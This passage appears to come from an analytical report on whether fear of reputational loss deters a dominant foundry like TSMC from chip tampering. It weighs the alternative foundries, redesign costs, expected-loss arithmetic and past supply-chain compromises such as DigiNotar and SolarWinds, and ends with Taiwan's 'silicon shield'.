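A customer doesn't need proof to leave, though. If Nvidia learned that someone had altered its processors inside TSMC's systems, it would have reason to worry regardless of whether the culprit was a manager, an engineer or a hacker. So b could be as high as the 0.8 in the earlier examples when the customer can show that the file it sent was clean, but it would be far lower for a trojan that might have come from the design. The culprit's identity probably matters more for s, since customers may forgive a company that was itself the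 victim of a crime.

### The alternatives in late 2026

TSMC received 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares cover chips of every generation. The often-quoted figure of about 90% for the most advanced chips comes from an estimate of factory capacity in Taiwan in 2019 and may be out of date.

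Nvidia alone would be too big a customer for the alternatives to TSMC. At its 2025 share of 19% of TSMC's revenue, Nvidia would have accounted for about $7.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung's whole foundry business had revenue of $3.26 billion that quarter, according to *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026). Revenue is a crude measure of capacity because prices differ, but by that measure Nvidia would need a supplier more than twice the size of Samsung's foundry business, which already has other customers.

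Intel and Samsung have the technology. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that both had 2 nm-class chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. But these were Intel's and Samsung's own products. A foundry also has to make other companies' designs in large numbers at a reasonable price, and both have much less of a record of doing that.

In November 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the first outside customer for 18A, its 2 nm-class process. Stan (2026), in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*, reports that the unnamed company will use an improved version called 18A-P. Intel has been making trial batches with it since June. The Japanese chip designer Socionext had already said in August that it would use 18A-P, and Intel didn't explain why the new customer counted as the first. Intel hasn't disclosed the order's size or when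 production will start, so 박 (2026), in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*, considers it too early to judge what the deal is worth. Shilov (2026), in *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*, reports that Intel plans to begin volume production with its next process, 14A, in 2028.

Intel has also run out of capacity after cancelling factories in three countries (James, 2026, *Intel's fab roadmap examined*). Some customers are considering buying shares in Intel or paying in advance to secure future production (Shilov, 2026, *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals*). They clearly want an alternative to TSMC, but a company that turned to Intel after a scandal would have to wait behind them.

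Samsung is preparing to make Tesla's AI5, a chip for self-driving systems, with its 2 nm process at a new factory in Taylor, Texas. Liang (2026) writes in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* that possible orders from Broadcom also depend on how well this factory performs. Lee (2026) writes in *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* that Amazon and Google are reportedly considering Samsung as well.

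Yield is the share of chips on each silicon disc that work. If 50% work instead of 80%, each working chip costs 60% more to make. In *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle*, Wang (2026) reports that Samsung still had trouble with its 2 nm yield in August, and that its foundry could be almost full by the end of the year after a long period with too few orders.

The remaining candidates are weaker. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with government support, aims to start mass-producing 2 nm chips in 2027, so it can't take large orders yet. SMIC, a Chinese foundry, has grown quickly, but US export controls keep it from buying the best manufacturing equipment. An American company that left TSMC for fear of tampering would also be unlikely to choose a Chinese supplier.

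### Moving a design

Even if Samsung had an empty factory, Nvidia couldn't reuse the layout file it had sent to TSMC, because the file describes shapes for one manufacturing process. Foundries have different rules for how thin and how close together the lines can be, different libraries of standard cells, and transistors that differ in speed and power consumption.

A customer that switches foundries can reuse its description of what the circuit should do, but it has to repeat the later design steps with the new foundry's cells. Signal timing will change, so engineers have to find and fix every path that has become too slow. Memory interfaces and other circuits that handle continuously varying voltages need more work, because engineers design them by hand around a particular transistor. The thousands of ready-made blocks that TSMC offers are also tied to its processes, so a customer that used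 them must find or develop replacements. The customer then needs new masks, trial chips, tests, and usually at least one round of corrections.

Tesla, for example, had planned to use both Samsung and TSMC for its AI5 chip, which meant paying for two physical designs. Nam (2026), in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*, reports that Samsung finished designing its own version in July.

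Companies rarely publish what it costs to move a chip design to another foundry. Industry estimates for designing a leading-edge chip from scratch run to several hundred million dollars, and moving an existing design should cost less. A reasonable guess is that the move takes one to two years before volume production can begin.

A large customer could afford to redesign its chips for another foundry. Nvidia paid TSMC about $23 billion in 2025, so even a $500 million redesign would cost only about 2% of a year's payments. The delay would do far more damage, since a company that sells nothing new for a year or two may lose its market to a competitor that stayed with TSMC. A small designer could probably find room at another foundry but might not be able to afford the redesign.

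Customers could switch foundries more easily for older generations of chips, because several foundries offer comparable processes and redesigns are much cheaper. TSMC could lose some of this business fairly quickly, but most of its revenue comes from advanced chips.

### How dominance affects the penalty

TSMC's dominance therefore raises V, because the company has more profit to lose, but lowers s for at least the first few years, because its customers have no other foundry to switch to. During that time, customers would have to punish TSMC in some way other than leaving.

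Leaving might not make a customer safer. The customer couldn't inspect Samsung's advanced chips any better than TSMC's, and Samsung and Intel, unlike TSMC, compete with some of their customers. If the culprit at TSMC was a corrupt engineer or a hacker, the same could happen at another foundry. A sensible customer might stay and insist on better security. It might also need TSMC to make clean replacements for the chips with the trojan. The scandal would then bring TSMC new orders, although TSMC would presumably have to bear the cost.

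TSMC's dominance also increases what an attacker can gain, because a trojan in its chips could reach most of the world's AI data centres, unlike one in a minor foundry's chips. A state might therefore offer TSMC far more than it would offer a smaller company, so TSMC's larger expected loss doesn't necessarily make its customers safer.

### Slower punishments

With more time, customers would have other options. The most obvious is to use a second supplier for each important chip, as Tesla is doing. A company that already has a working design at Samsung can move orders there within months, as far as Samsung's capacity allows. Many customers regard a second design as an unnecessary expense, but after a scandal they might see it as cheap insurance. They could start with the next generation of a chip, which they have to design anyway.

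Customers can also move part of their work to another supplier. Rojas (2026) reports in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* that Microsoft has agreed to use Intel's packaging technology. Microsoft can gain some experience with Intel this way without moving production of its chips.

Governments could help customers leave sooner by paying for rival factories. Japan is already funding Rapidus, and the United States has subsidised both Intel and Samsung's factory in Texas. They did this without any evidence of tampering, mainly because they worry about depending on Taiwan. A proven trojan would make further spending much easier to justify. But a new factory takes several years to build and may not work well even then, as Samsung's yields show.

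Once real alternatives exist, TSMC would also earn less from the customers that stay, because they could demand lower prices. TSMC expected an operating profit of 56% to 58% of revenue for the third quarter of 2026. At 57%, a 10% price cut with no loss of orders would reduce operating profit by about 18%. So s can be substantial even if few customers leave completely.

Customers could demand more inspection straight away. They might ask for records of every edit to their files, or send their own people to watch the work. This would cost TSMC little compared with losing orders, so it would be a weak punishment. It would mainly raise p for any later trojan.

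Customers don't need another supplier to sue, either. They could claim the cost of replacing the chips and their lost sales, and their own customers might sue them. So liability is most valuable as a deterrent in the years when s is low. But a court requires better proof than a worried customer does, which makes the problems with blame more serious. Contracts commonly limit what a supplier has to pay. And a company that will depend on TSMC for the next three years may prefer a quiet settlement to a lawsuit, especially when TSMC's factories are full and other customers want its place.

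### The $24 billion example with a delay

The earlier example assumed a 10% chance of discovery and an 80% chance of blame. It gave an expected loss of $24 billion for a foundry that makes $60 billion a year and would immediately and permanently lose half of that.

Now suppose that it loses only 10% of its profit in each of the first three years after exposure, because most customers can't leave, and 50% in every later year. At the same discount rate of 10%, the first three years of profit have a present value of $149 billion, and all later years together have a present value of $451 billion. The loss if customers blame the foundry is

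0.1 × $149 billion + 0.5 × $451 billion = $240 billion

and the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.8 × $240 billion = $19.2 billion. So three years of near-immunity reduce the deterrent by only a fifth. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions about s.

| Share of profit lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 50% from the start | $24.0 billion |
| 10% for three years, then 80% | $30.0 billion |
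| 10% for three years, then 50% | $19.2 billion |
| 10% for ten years, then 50% | $12.2 billion |
| 10% forever | $4.8 billion |

In this example, the dominant foundry still has the larger expected loss. A foundry with a tenth of the profit, whose customers could all leave at once, would have an expected loss of at most $4.8 billion. The dominant foundry's expected loss falls to that level only if its customers never manage to leave.

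The delay matters more to individual managers. A manager who cares only about the next three years would count just $1.2 billion of the $19.2 billion. If the trojan were not discovered until three years after the foundry planted it, the $19.2 billion would be worth $14.4 billion at the time of the decision.

Recent experience suggests that customers could need more than three years to build up an alternative. They already have a strong commercial reason to look elsewhere, because TSMC can't make enough advanced chips for all of them. Yet its share of foundry revenue rose from 70.2% in the second quarter of 2025 (Asia Business Daily, *TSMC Surpasses 70% Global Foundry Market Share... Samsung Sees Slight Decline*) to 72.5% a year later. A proven trojan would be a much stronger reason to leave than a shortage, and it might persuade customers to accept lower yields and higher prices that they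 now refuse, but it wouldn't give Samsung or Intel any more factories in the first few years.

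## What happened to suppliers whose products were compromised

The earlier examples used invented values for s, the share of future profit that a foundry would lose if customers blamed it for a trojan. No leading foundry has been through such a scandal, so there are no real figures to use. But governments and hackers have compromised the products of other technology companies, and several more companies have faced unproven accusations. Their later sales and share prices give some idea of whether exposure ruins a supplier.

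### DigiNotar and Comodo

The Dutch company DigiNotar sold digital certificates, small files in which an issuer vouches for a website's identity. A site sends its certificate to each browser that connects to it. Browsers come with a list of trusted issuers, and any issuer on the list can vouch for any site (Arnbak 2012, *Certificate Authority Collapse*). Someone who takes over one small issuer can therefore impersonate Google, even if Google has never dealt with that issuer. DigiNotar was a small issuer, which the American security company VASCO bought for €10 million in January 2011 (Lamandé 2011, *VASCO Data Security Announces the Acquisition of DigiNotar B.V*).

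*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report by the security firm Fox-IT, describes the break-in at DigiNotar. An intruder got into the company's web servers on 17 June 2011, moved through the network to the servers that issued certificates, and produced the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July. It revoked the rogue certificates it knew about and hired a security company, but it didn't tell the public. On 28 August somebody posted a rogue certificate for Google's sites online. By then an attacker had been using it for weeks to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Several traces of the intruder also led to Iran.

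The investigators found 531 rogue certificates but couldn't tell whether there were more. The intruder had controlled all eight issuing servers and could edit DigiNotar's logs, which were kept on those same servers. A rogue certificate might also look exactly like a genuine one. So nobody could rely on any certificate from those servers, and the industry's standards required software makers to stop trusting all of them.

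By 10 September, Apple, Microsoft, Mozilla and others had released updates that rejected DigiNotar's certificates. *The impact of Diginotar on Certificate Authorities and trust* (Hofman, 2011) notes an exception for the Netherlands, where the government used the certificates for its online services and needed time to replace them. On 14 September, the Dutch telecoms regulator ended DigiNotar's registration as an issuer of legally recognised certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the rogue certificate appeared online. VASCO's *Form 10-K* gives the loss of registration as the reason.

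DigiNotar therefore fits the claim that exposure means ruin, but it fell because a few software companies made its certificates worthless to all its customers at once. Visitors to any website that kept one would have seen a security warning. Customers could easily have chosen to leave, since there were hundreds of other issuers, but the warnings forced them to.

The damage also stayed within DigiNotar. Its parent company, VASCO (2011), estimated its own losses at $3.3 million to $4.8 million, before any legal claims. VASCO gave up the certificate business, but revenue from its other security products rose 56% that year, to $168 million. Banks that used those products evidently didn't hold the scandal against VASCO.

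Comodo, a much larger issuer than DigiNotar, survived a similar break-in in March 2011. An intruder obtained rogue certificates from Comodo, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues found the intruder's signature in a script on one of DigiNotar's servers. Browser makers kept Comodo on their lists, and its certificate business still operates as Sectigo. The Register (2011) compared large issuers to banks that were "too big to fail", because browser makers couldn't remove one without disrupting huge parts of the internet.

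Comodo and DigiNotar differed in how they responded as well as in size. Comodo quickly identified nine rogue certificates and told the browser makers, who could block only those nine. DigiNotar kept quiet for more than a month and never managed to produce a complete list. A small issuer that had behaved like Comodo might have survived too.

### SolarWinds

The attack on SolarWinds is the closest parallel to a foundry trojan. SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. Intruders put malware on the automated build system that turns Orion's source code into the finished program, and the malware added malicious code during that step. A programmer who checked the source code would have found nothing wrong, just as a chip designer can't find a foundry's changes by checking its own layout file.

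SolarWinds released the doctored versions between March and June 2020, as its chief executive, Ramakrishna (2021), told the US Senate. The tampering went unnoticed until December, when FireEye, a security company that used Orion, investigated a breach of its own network. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, and nobody has suggested that SolarWinds took part.

SolarWinds' shares lost about 40% of their value within a week, but most customers stayed. In the first quarter of 2021, 87% of them renewed their maintenance contracts, according to CRN's *SolarWinds Notches 87 Percent Customer Renewal Rate Despite Hack* (2021). The usual rate was above 90%, and the company had feared it would fall to the low to mid 80s. Its finance chief said that US government customers were renewing as well, although they took more persuading. For 2021 as a whole, the rate was 88%,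 according to Fintool's transcript of the company's results call.

SolarWinds' revenue barely changed. Fortune (2021) reports that it was $181.3 million in the third quarter of 2021, 1.9% lower than a year earlier. Fourth-quarter revenue beat the company's forecast. Renewal rates don't count potential customers whom the scandal may have put off, but a large loss of new business would soon have reduced revenue. The company also had to pay for lawyers and better security, so its profit probably fell more than its sales. It was still independent when it published results in February 2024 (SolarWinds, 2024), and the investment firm Turn/River bought it the next year for $4.4 billion.

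SolarWinds' customers had good reasons to stay. Other companies sell network-monitoring software, but a large organisation that drops Orion has to connect thousands of devices to a new system and retrain its staff. SolarWinds could also send out a clean version within days, and could present itself as the victim of a foreign intelligence service that might have broken into a competitor just as easily.

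### Cisco and Gemalto

Two other suppliers found out from leaked documents that Western intelligence agencies had targeted their products.

In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published photographs from an internal US National Security Agency (NSA) document. They showed agency staff opening a box with the logo of Cisco, the largest maker of network equipment. The NSA had been intercepting shipments, adding spying implants to the equipment and sending it on to the buyers. Cisco said it hadn't known about this or cooperated, according to Reason's *Router Company Begs Obama to Stop NSA Tampering*. Its chief executive, John Chambers, complained in a letter to President Obama. Chambers warned that such allegations, if true, would hurt sales of all American network technology (Scuiletti, 2014).

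Cisco had just announced that orders from emerging markets were down 7% on the year before, with falls of 27% in Brazil and 28% in Russia, according to Common Dreams (2014). But customers had made those decisions before they saw the photographs. At most, they were reacting to Edward Snowden's earlier disclosures about NSA surveillance, which began in June 2013. Cisco told investors that some customers in developing economies had delayed purchases because of the scandal, as Silicon UK's *Cisco's Chambers Writes To Obama Over NSA Spying* reports. In November 2013, when its shares had their worst day since February 2011, it had also blamed the NSA for part of its weak sales in China, according to the Ron Paul Institute's *Cisco blames NSA Spying for Reduced Sales* (2013). But Cisco had an interest in blaming someone else for disappointing sales, and several emerging economies were slowing at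 the time.

The effect on Cisco seems to have been small, judging by its total revenue. Revenue fell by 3%, to $47.1 billion, in the financial year that ended in July 2014, and rose by 4% the year after, the first full year after the photographs appeared. Many customers had built their networks around Cisco's equipment. Those who distrusted the NSA could buy from a Chinese company such as Huawei, but then they might have to worry about Chinese intelligence.

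Cisco also found an inexpensive way to protect its most concerned customers. It began sending their equipment to addresses unconnected to them, so that the NSA wouldn't know which boxes to open (Schneier, 2015, *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*).

Gemalto was the world's largest maker of SIM cards. Each card contains a secret key that encrypts the phone's traffic, so anyone with a copy of the key may be able to listen in. In February 2015 The Intercept, a news site, used Snowden's documents to report that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had hacked Gemalto to steal large numbers of keys.

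Gemalto published its findings within a week. It had noticed two sophisticated intrusions in 2010 and 2011, and it concluded that an operation by the two agencies "probably happened". But it said the attackers had reached only its office networks and couldn't have stolen keys on a massive scale. According to The Next Web (2015), Gemalto also said it had never sold SIM cards to four of the twelve phone companies named in the documents. If so, the agencies must have been getting keys from other suppliers too.

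These findings deserve some scepticism, because Gemalto had a strong interest in a reassuring answer and spent only a few days investigating what two of the world's most capable intelligence agencies had done about five years earlier. Still, there is little public evidence that customers left. Switching would have been fairly easy, since SIM cards follow common standards and phone companies often buy them from more than one supplier. But customers had no particular reason to think another supplier's keys were safer. Gemalto's shares fell on the news, and the company stayed independent until the French defence and electronics group Thales bought it in 2019 for about €4.8 billion.

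### Accusations without proof

In 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to motherboards made by Supermicro, an American server company. Supermicro denied the story, as did Apple, which the article had named as a victim. SecurityWeek reported that an outside firm tested a sample of motherboards, including the type in the article, and found nothing, but that Bloomberg stood by its story. Supermicro later issued a statement quoting several senior US officials who said they had seen no evidence for the story. Testing a sample can't rule out that a few altered boards went to selected customers, but nobody has publicly produced one.

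Supermicro's shares fell by around 40% on the day of the report. They were still 20% below their earlier price in December, according to Business Insider (2018). Investors may have been unusually nervous because the company was late with its accounts and Nasdaq had suspended its shares in August.

Customers reacted much less than investors did. Servers consist largely of standard parts, so a buyer who distrusts Supermicro can go to Dell or many other companies. Yet Supermicro's revenue rose from $3.36 billion in the year to June 2018 to $3.50 billion in the year to June 2019. Demand for AI servers later raised it to about $22 billion. The largest customers stayed calmer probably because they could examine their own motherboards instead of relying on a magazine. If Apple had confirmed the story, Supermicro might have lost a great deal.

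Nvidia faced an accusation of this kind in 2025 over its H20 chip, an AI processor for the Chinese market that was slow enough to comply with the US export rules of the time. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called "backdoor safety risks" (Fortune, 2025). The regulator suspected that someone could track the chips or switch them off remotely, but it published no proof. According to CPO Magazine, it relied on information from unnamed American security experts. It also pointed to American politicians who wanted exported chips to include tracking functions, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

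Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor that would let someone access or control them remotely. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it also argued that chips should never have such features, citing as a warning the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip that the US government had designed with built-in access for the authorities.

Sales of the H20 collapsed, but mostly before the summons. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the US government began to require an export licence. In the next quarter it sold none to customers in China. The US then reversed its policy, but a few weeks later the summons made the chip's prospects uncertain again (Reuters, *Nvidia denies backdoor risks in H20 AI chip amid China's cybersecurity concerns*, 2025). In the quarter that ended in October, Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth.

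The backdoor suspicion may have contributed to that last figure, but it's impossible to say how much. Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20 and wanted them to use Chinese chips. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China for the missing orders. A government that wants to promote its own chipmakers benefits from doubts about a foreign rival, whether or not it believes them. So the case is much better evidence of how a government can use a suspicion than of what customers do when they are free to choose.

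At the end of 2026, there still appears to be no published proof of a backdoor in the H20. The chip has become less important because the US government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to China. Nvidia's sales there continue to depend mainly on what the two governments permit. Customers elsewhere kept buying, as Nvidia's growing orders at TSMC show.

TSMC manufactured the H20, but the regulator addressed its questions to Nvidia and cited American politicians. This is slight evidence about b, the chance that people blame the foundry. When the designer's own government has an obvious motive for wanting a backdoor, people may never suspect the foundry.

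### Share prices after security breaches

Famous cases may be unusual, so larger samples are useful. In an event study, researchers use how a company's shares normally move with the market to predict their return for the days around some news, then subtract that prediction from the actual return. If investors judge the news correctly, the difference reflects all the losses they expect the news to cause the company, including lost future sales, fines and legal costs, so it is a rough measure of s.

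*The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) examines 776 news items about cyberattacks on companies listed in the United States between 2012 and 2022. The average stock market loss was 0.15% on the day of the news, 0.30% over the three days around it, and 0.39% over eleven days, though the eleven-day figure was not statistically distinguishable from chance. The paper converts the one-day loss to $309 million per company, based on an average company value of $206 billion. A few very large companies raise that average, so a typical company would have lost far less. Losses were larger for severe attacks and for companies that had not been attacked before.

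Even these small losses may be partly due to chance. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues found an average three-day loss of about 0.8% across 167 incidents. That loss is statistically significant by standard tests, but they could no longer rule out chance after accounting for two facts: shares of similar companies tend to move together, and share prices swing more than usual around such news. The exception was incidents in which attackers obtained data, where the loss averaged about 1.3%.

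Mishra (2026), in *The Sustained Negative Impacts of Cyber Incidents on Shareholder Value*, reports a larger effect over a longer period. Researchers at ISS, a company that advises investors, followed American companies after 176 incidents from 2022 to 2024 that each affected at least 10,000 people. After about a year, the companies' shares had done 4.9% worse than the average company's. Banks and healthcare companies accounted for more than half of the incidents, but ISS found gaps within those two industries as well, so the mix of industries probably doesn't explain the result. Other differences between companies might. For example, a badly run company could have both weak security and disappointing profits, and the profits would affect its shares over a year even without a hack. ISS also sells ratings of companies' cyber risk, so it benefits from showing that the risk is expensive.

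Most of these incidents were thefts of a company's own data, such as customers' names and card numbers. A trojan in the product would be more serious. Telang and Wattal (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements*, found that a software maker's shares fell by around 0.6% on average when someone announced a security flaw in its product. They suggest that the losses may not be heavier because customers find it hard to switch and can't easily sue. But these flaws were accidental, and customers expect software to have some.

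The table uses these results as values of s for TSMC and keeps the earlier assumptions of a 10% chance of discovery, an 80% chance of blame, and future profit worth $807 billion.

| Share of future profit lost | Where the figure comes from | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Average three-day loss in the largest study | $0.2 billion |
| 4.9% | Average gap after a year in the ISS study | $3.2 billion |
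| 40% | Fall in SolarWinds's shares in the first week | $26 billion |
| 50% | The earlier assumption | $32 billion |
| 100% | DigiNotar | $65 billion |

The figures in the first two rows are almost certainly too low for a trojan in an advanced chip, because those events were much milder. SolarWinds was a more similar event, but its figure may be too high. Investors sold before they knew how customers would respond, and in the first year the company lost only a few percent more of its customers than usual. So the earlier assumption of 50% looks possible, but it seems to underestimate customers' willingness to forgive.

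### Switching, proof and complicity

The next table sorts the cases by how easily customers could switch to another supplier, starting with the easiest. These ratings are rough judgements.

| Supplier | Who was responsible | Did the supplier take part? | Ease of switching | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | Intruder traced to Iran | No, but it hid the break-in | Easy, and software makers forced it | Bankrupt within 23 days |
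| Supermicro | China, according to a disputed report | No evidence of it | Easy | Shares down 20% after two months, sales up |
| Gemalto | Probably the NSA and GCHQ | No evidence of it | Fairly easy | Stayed in business, sold for €4.8 billion |
| Comodo | Intruder, possibly the same as at DigiNotar | No | Easy for websites, but browser makers couldn't easily drop it | Stayed in business |
| Cisco | NSA | It denies knowing | Moderate | Revenue down 3%, then up 4% |
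| SolarWinds | Russian intelligence, according to the US | No | Hard | Renewals down from over 90% to 88% |
| Nvidia (H20) | Nobody, as far as is known | It denies any backdoor | Hard | Chinese sales collapsed, mainly for political reasons |

Of the seven suppliers, only DigiNotar went bankrupt, so exposure doesn't always ruin a supplier. Customers' ability to switch easily wasn't enough to cause bankruptcy either, because Supermicro and Gemalto survived. There was no proof against Supermicro, and Gemalto could at least argue that most keys were safe. In DigiNotar's case, the proof was public, the company couldn't say which of its products were genuine, and a few software makers could shut it out of the market. A single bankruptcy isn't enough to show which of these circumstances was decisive.

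TSMC's position is more like that of SolarWinds or Comodo, because its customers would need years to move most of their orders. No one can make TSMC's products useless overnight, as browser makers can with certificates. A large government could ban TSMC's products, but its own industries would then go without advanced chips.

TSMC might resemble DigiNotar in one respect. If an intruder had been able to edit layout files for a year, customers might suspect every chip from that year, and they have no good way to inspect the most advanced ones. TSMC would need records that the intruder couldn't have altered. The logging scheme in *Fab Forensics* would help because the foundry sends each record to the customer as the work proceeds.

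SolarWinds could give Orion's users a corrected version to install, but compromised TSMC chips would have to be physically replaced. A large data centre might have to buy tens of thousands of processors again and wait months for them. The bill could therefore be far higher than in any of the software cases, even if no customer left.

None of the seven suppliers in the table is known to have helped compromise its own products. The best-known candidates for complicity are Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that intelligence agencies secretly owned, and RSA, an American security company that reportedly took money from the NSA. The cases in the table therefore can't show how customers would treat a foundry whose management had knowingly altered their chips. Customers would probably be much less forgiving. A company that has suffered a break-in can promise better security, but few customers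 would believe a promise from managers who had deliberately deceived them.

The cases are better evidence about penetration by outsiders than about a decision by TSMC's management to tamper with chips. They suggest that a supplier whose products an outsider has compromised usually loses only a modest share of its business. This weakens the argument that fear of exposure will make a foundry guard against intruders as if its survival depended on it. SolarWinds, for example, had less to fear from poor security before 2020 than people would have guessed.

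These conclusions rest on very few cases, none of which involved a leading foundry. Most concerned software, digital keys or finished equipment. The cases were also about spying, and customers might respond more harshly to a trojan that destroyed equipment or killed people, as the booby-trapped pagers in Lebanon did in 2024.

Undiscovered cases are missing from this record, and the known ones suggest there could be many. The doctored versions of Orion were in use for about nine months before anyone noticed. The NSA document with the photographs of the Cisco box was four years old when Greenwald published it, and the public learned of the operation against Gemalto after about four years. FireEye discovered the Orion attack because it was a victim, and an Iranian user drew attention to DigiNotar after his browser flagged the rogue Google certificate. The operations against Cisco and Gemalto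 became public only because Snowden took the documents.

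## What Taiwan itself would lose

According to the reputational argument, a scandal that drove away TSMC's customers would also leave Taiwan more exposed to attack. That claim depends on whether and how the chips protect Taiwan.

### Addison's article and Tsai's essay

The idea of a silicon shield began in journalism, with Craig Addison's *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (2000). Addison pointed out that Taiwan had become the world's third-largest producer of computer hardware, and that American companies such as IBM, Dell and Cisco relied on it. He argued that a Chinese attack would cut off their supply and wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology shares. He compared Taiwan's chips to Kuwait's oil, which he thought was the main reason for the Gulf War of 1991, and considered it "highly probable" that the United States would act to protect its supply.

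In May 2001, Addison previewed his book *Silicon Shield* in the Taipei Times. He wrote that more than 300 American fabless designers got over half of their silicon wafers from Taiwanese foundries. By then he was calling US intervention "certain". A month earlier, President George W. Bush had said the US military would protect Taiwan.

Neither article mentions China's own need for Taiwanese chips, which many people now regard as the core of the theory. Asia Times calls this the updated version. Domino Theory, a magazine about Taiwan, credits it to Addison's 2000 article, but the text doesn't support that. Addison later moved toward this view, and by the time of his 2009 documentary he was arguing that an attack would be self-destructive for China because it would disrupt an industry the whole world economy relied on (Taipei Times (2009)).

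The silicon shield now combines two claims: that China will spare Taiwan to protect its own chip supply, and that the United States and its allies will defend Taiwan to protect theirs. Either could be true without the other, and a trojan would affect them differently.

Taiwan's president at the time, Tsai Ing-wen, brought the term to a much wider audience in *Taiwan and the Fight for Democracy* (2021), a long essay in *Foreign Affairs*. In one sentence, she called the chip industry a "silicon shield" that helps Taiwan protect itself and others when authoritarian governments try to disrupt supply chains. She didn't explain whether she expected the chips to restrain China, to bring in allies, or both.

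### Volume and trust

Addison and Tsai wrote about the supply of chips, not what might be hidden in them. Taiwan is safer if other countries depend on its chips, and the reputational argument adds that they will accept depending on a single source only if they trust what it ships.

That step is weaker than it sounds, because a buyer can depend on a supplier it distrusts. Many European countries kept buying Russian gas long after they had stopped trusting Russia, since they had no quick replacement. Customers would likewise need years to replace TSMC, and until then the United States would have almost as much reason as before to keep the factories out of Chinese hands. Distrust would mainly affect how much governments and companies spent on alternatives, so a trojan would weaken the shield over a decade or so rather than remove it at once.

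Some Taiwanese officials do talk about trust. In September 2026, President Lai Ching-te called Taiwan a trusted partner that keeps its promises to supply the world (Taipei Times, *Taiwan’s chip prowess built on democracy, Lai says*, 2026). In October, he predicted that the world would rely more and more on Taiwan's "trusted supply chain" (Focus Taiwan, *AI demand highlights Taiwan's semiconductor capabilities*, 2026). In November, Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung told American readers that Taiwan was a trusted partner and "indispensable" to US ambitions in AI (Voice of America, *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race*, 2026).

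Other officials have spoken only about the supply of chips. In 2022 the economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, said that an invasion would make Taiwan's chips unavailable and that the whole world would suffer (Taipei Times (2022)). That would be true even if nobody trusted the chips. Tsai's sentence in *Foreign Affairs* was also about disrupted supply.

Even Lai and Lin seem to have meant mostly that Taiwan delivers its chips and is on the right side politically. None of their reported remarks is about altered chips. Roger Chifeng Liu, an academic, comes closest to linking trust with manufacturing integrity in *Beyond the Silicon Shield*. He notes that American worries about counterfeit or compromised parts from China have made Taiwan more valuable as a "trusted supplier", including for military equipment such as the F-35 fighter. But he adds that Taiwan can keep this status only if it stays politically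 aligned with the United States and complies with US export controls. Washington's trust in Taiwan therefore depends partly on Taiwan giving up supply neutrality.

### Does China need the chips?

Estimates of how much China depends on Taiwan vary widely. Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* put China's own production in 2022 at about 6% of what its electronics industry needed, and TSMC's share of the shortfall at 70%. That is hard to reconcile with Domino Theory's 2024 figure of about 36% for all of Taiwan's share of China's imported chips. Mark Liu, TSMC's chairman in 2022, said that China accounted for about 10% of the company's business. That figure probably understates China's dependence, because TSMC bills Apple for chips that go into iPhones assembled in China.

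US export controls have reduced China's access to the most advanced chips. An article in the Taipei Times (2022) warned that cutting China off completely could leave it with nothing to lose by invading. In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue that a war might even let China catch up in AI, because America's narrow lead depends largely on chips from Taiwan. If the factories stopped, the United States would lose its source of these chips, while China would lose much less because it can't buy most of them anyway. China would also have a reason to act soon, because new factories in Arizona will gradually make the United States less dependent on Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick didn't expect meaningful US independence before 2030.

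They don't predict an invasion. They list several reasons for President Xi Jinping to wait, including a weak economy, corruption in the armed forces and their lack of combat experience. Chinese leaders may also doubt that AI will soon give anyone a decisive advantage.

If the United States would lose its lead in AI without Taiwan's chips, it has a stronger reason to fight for them, and China has to take that into account. Export controls weaken China's reason to spare Taiwan but leave intact, or even strengthen, America's reason to defend it. The net effect depends on how likely Chinese leaders think American intervention is, which outsiders can't observe. It also changes with US policy. In December 2025, Washington decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, which gave China back some of what it would lose in a war.

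### Political motives

Many Taiwanese experts think chips have little to do with China's decision whether to invade. A researcher at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, told Domino Theory that China would invade out of nationalism, not for TSMC. Mark Liu said in 2023 that chips would neither cause an invasion nor prevent one. Taiwan's economy ministry played down the silicon shield in 2021, saying China's "aim is not the semiconductor industry" (Taipei Times (2022)). In the same article, Wallace Gregson, a retired American general, pointed out that close trade ties among European countries hadn't prevented war in 1914.

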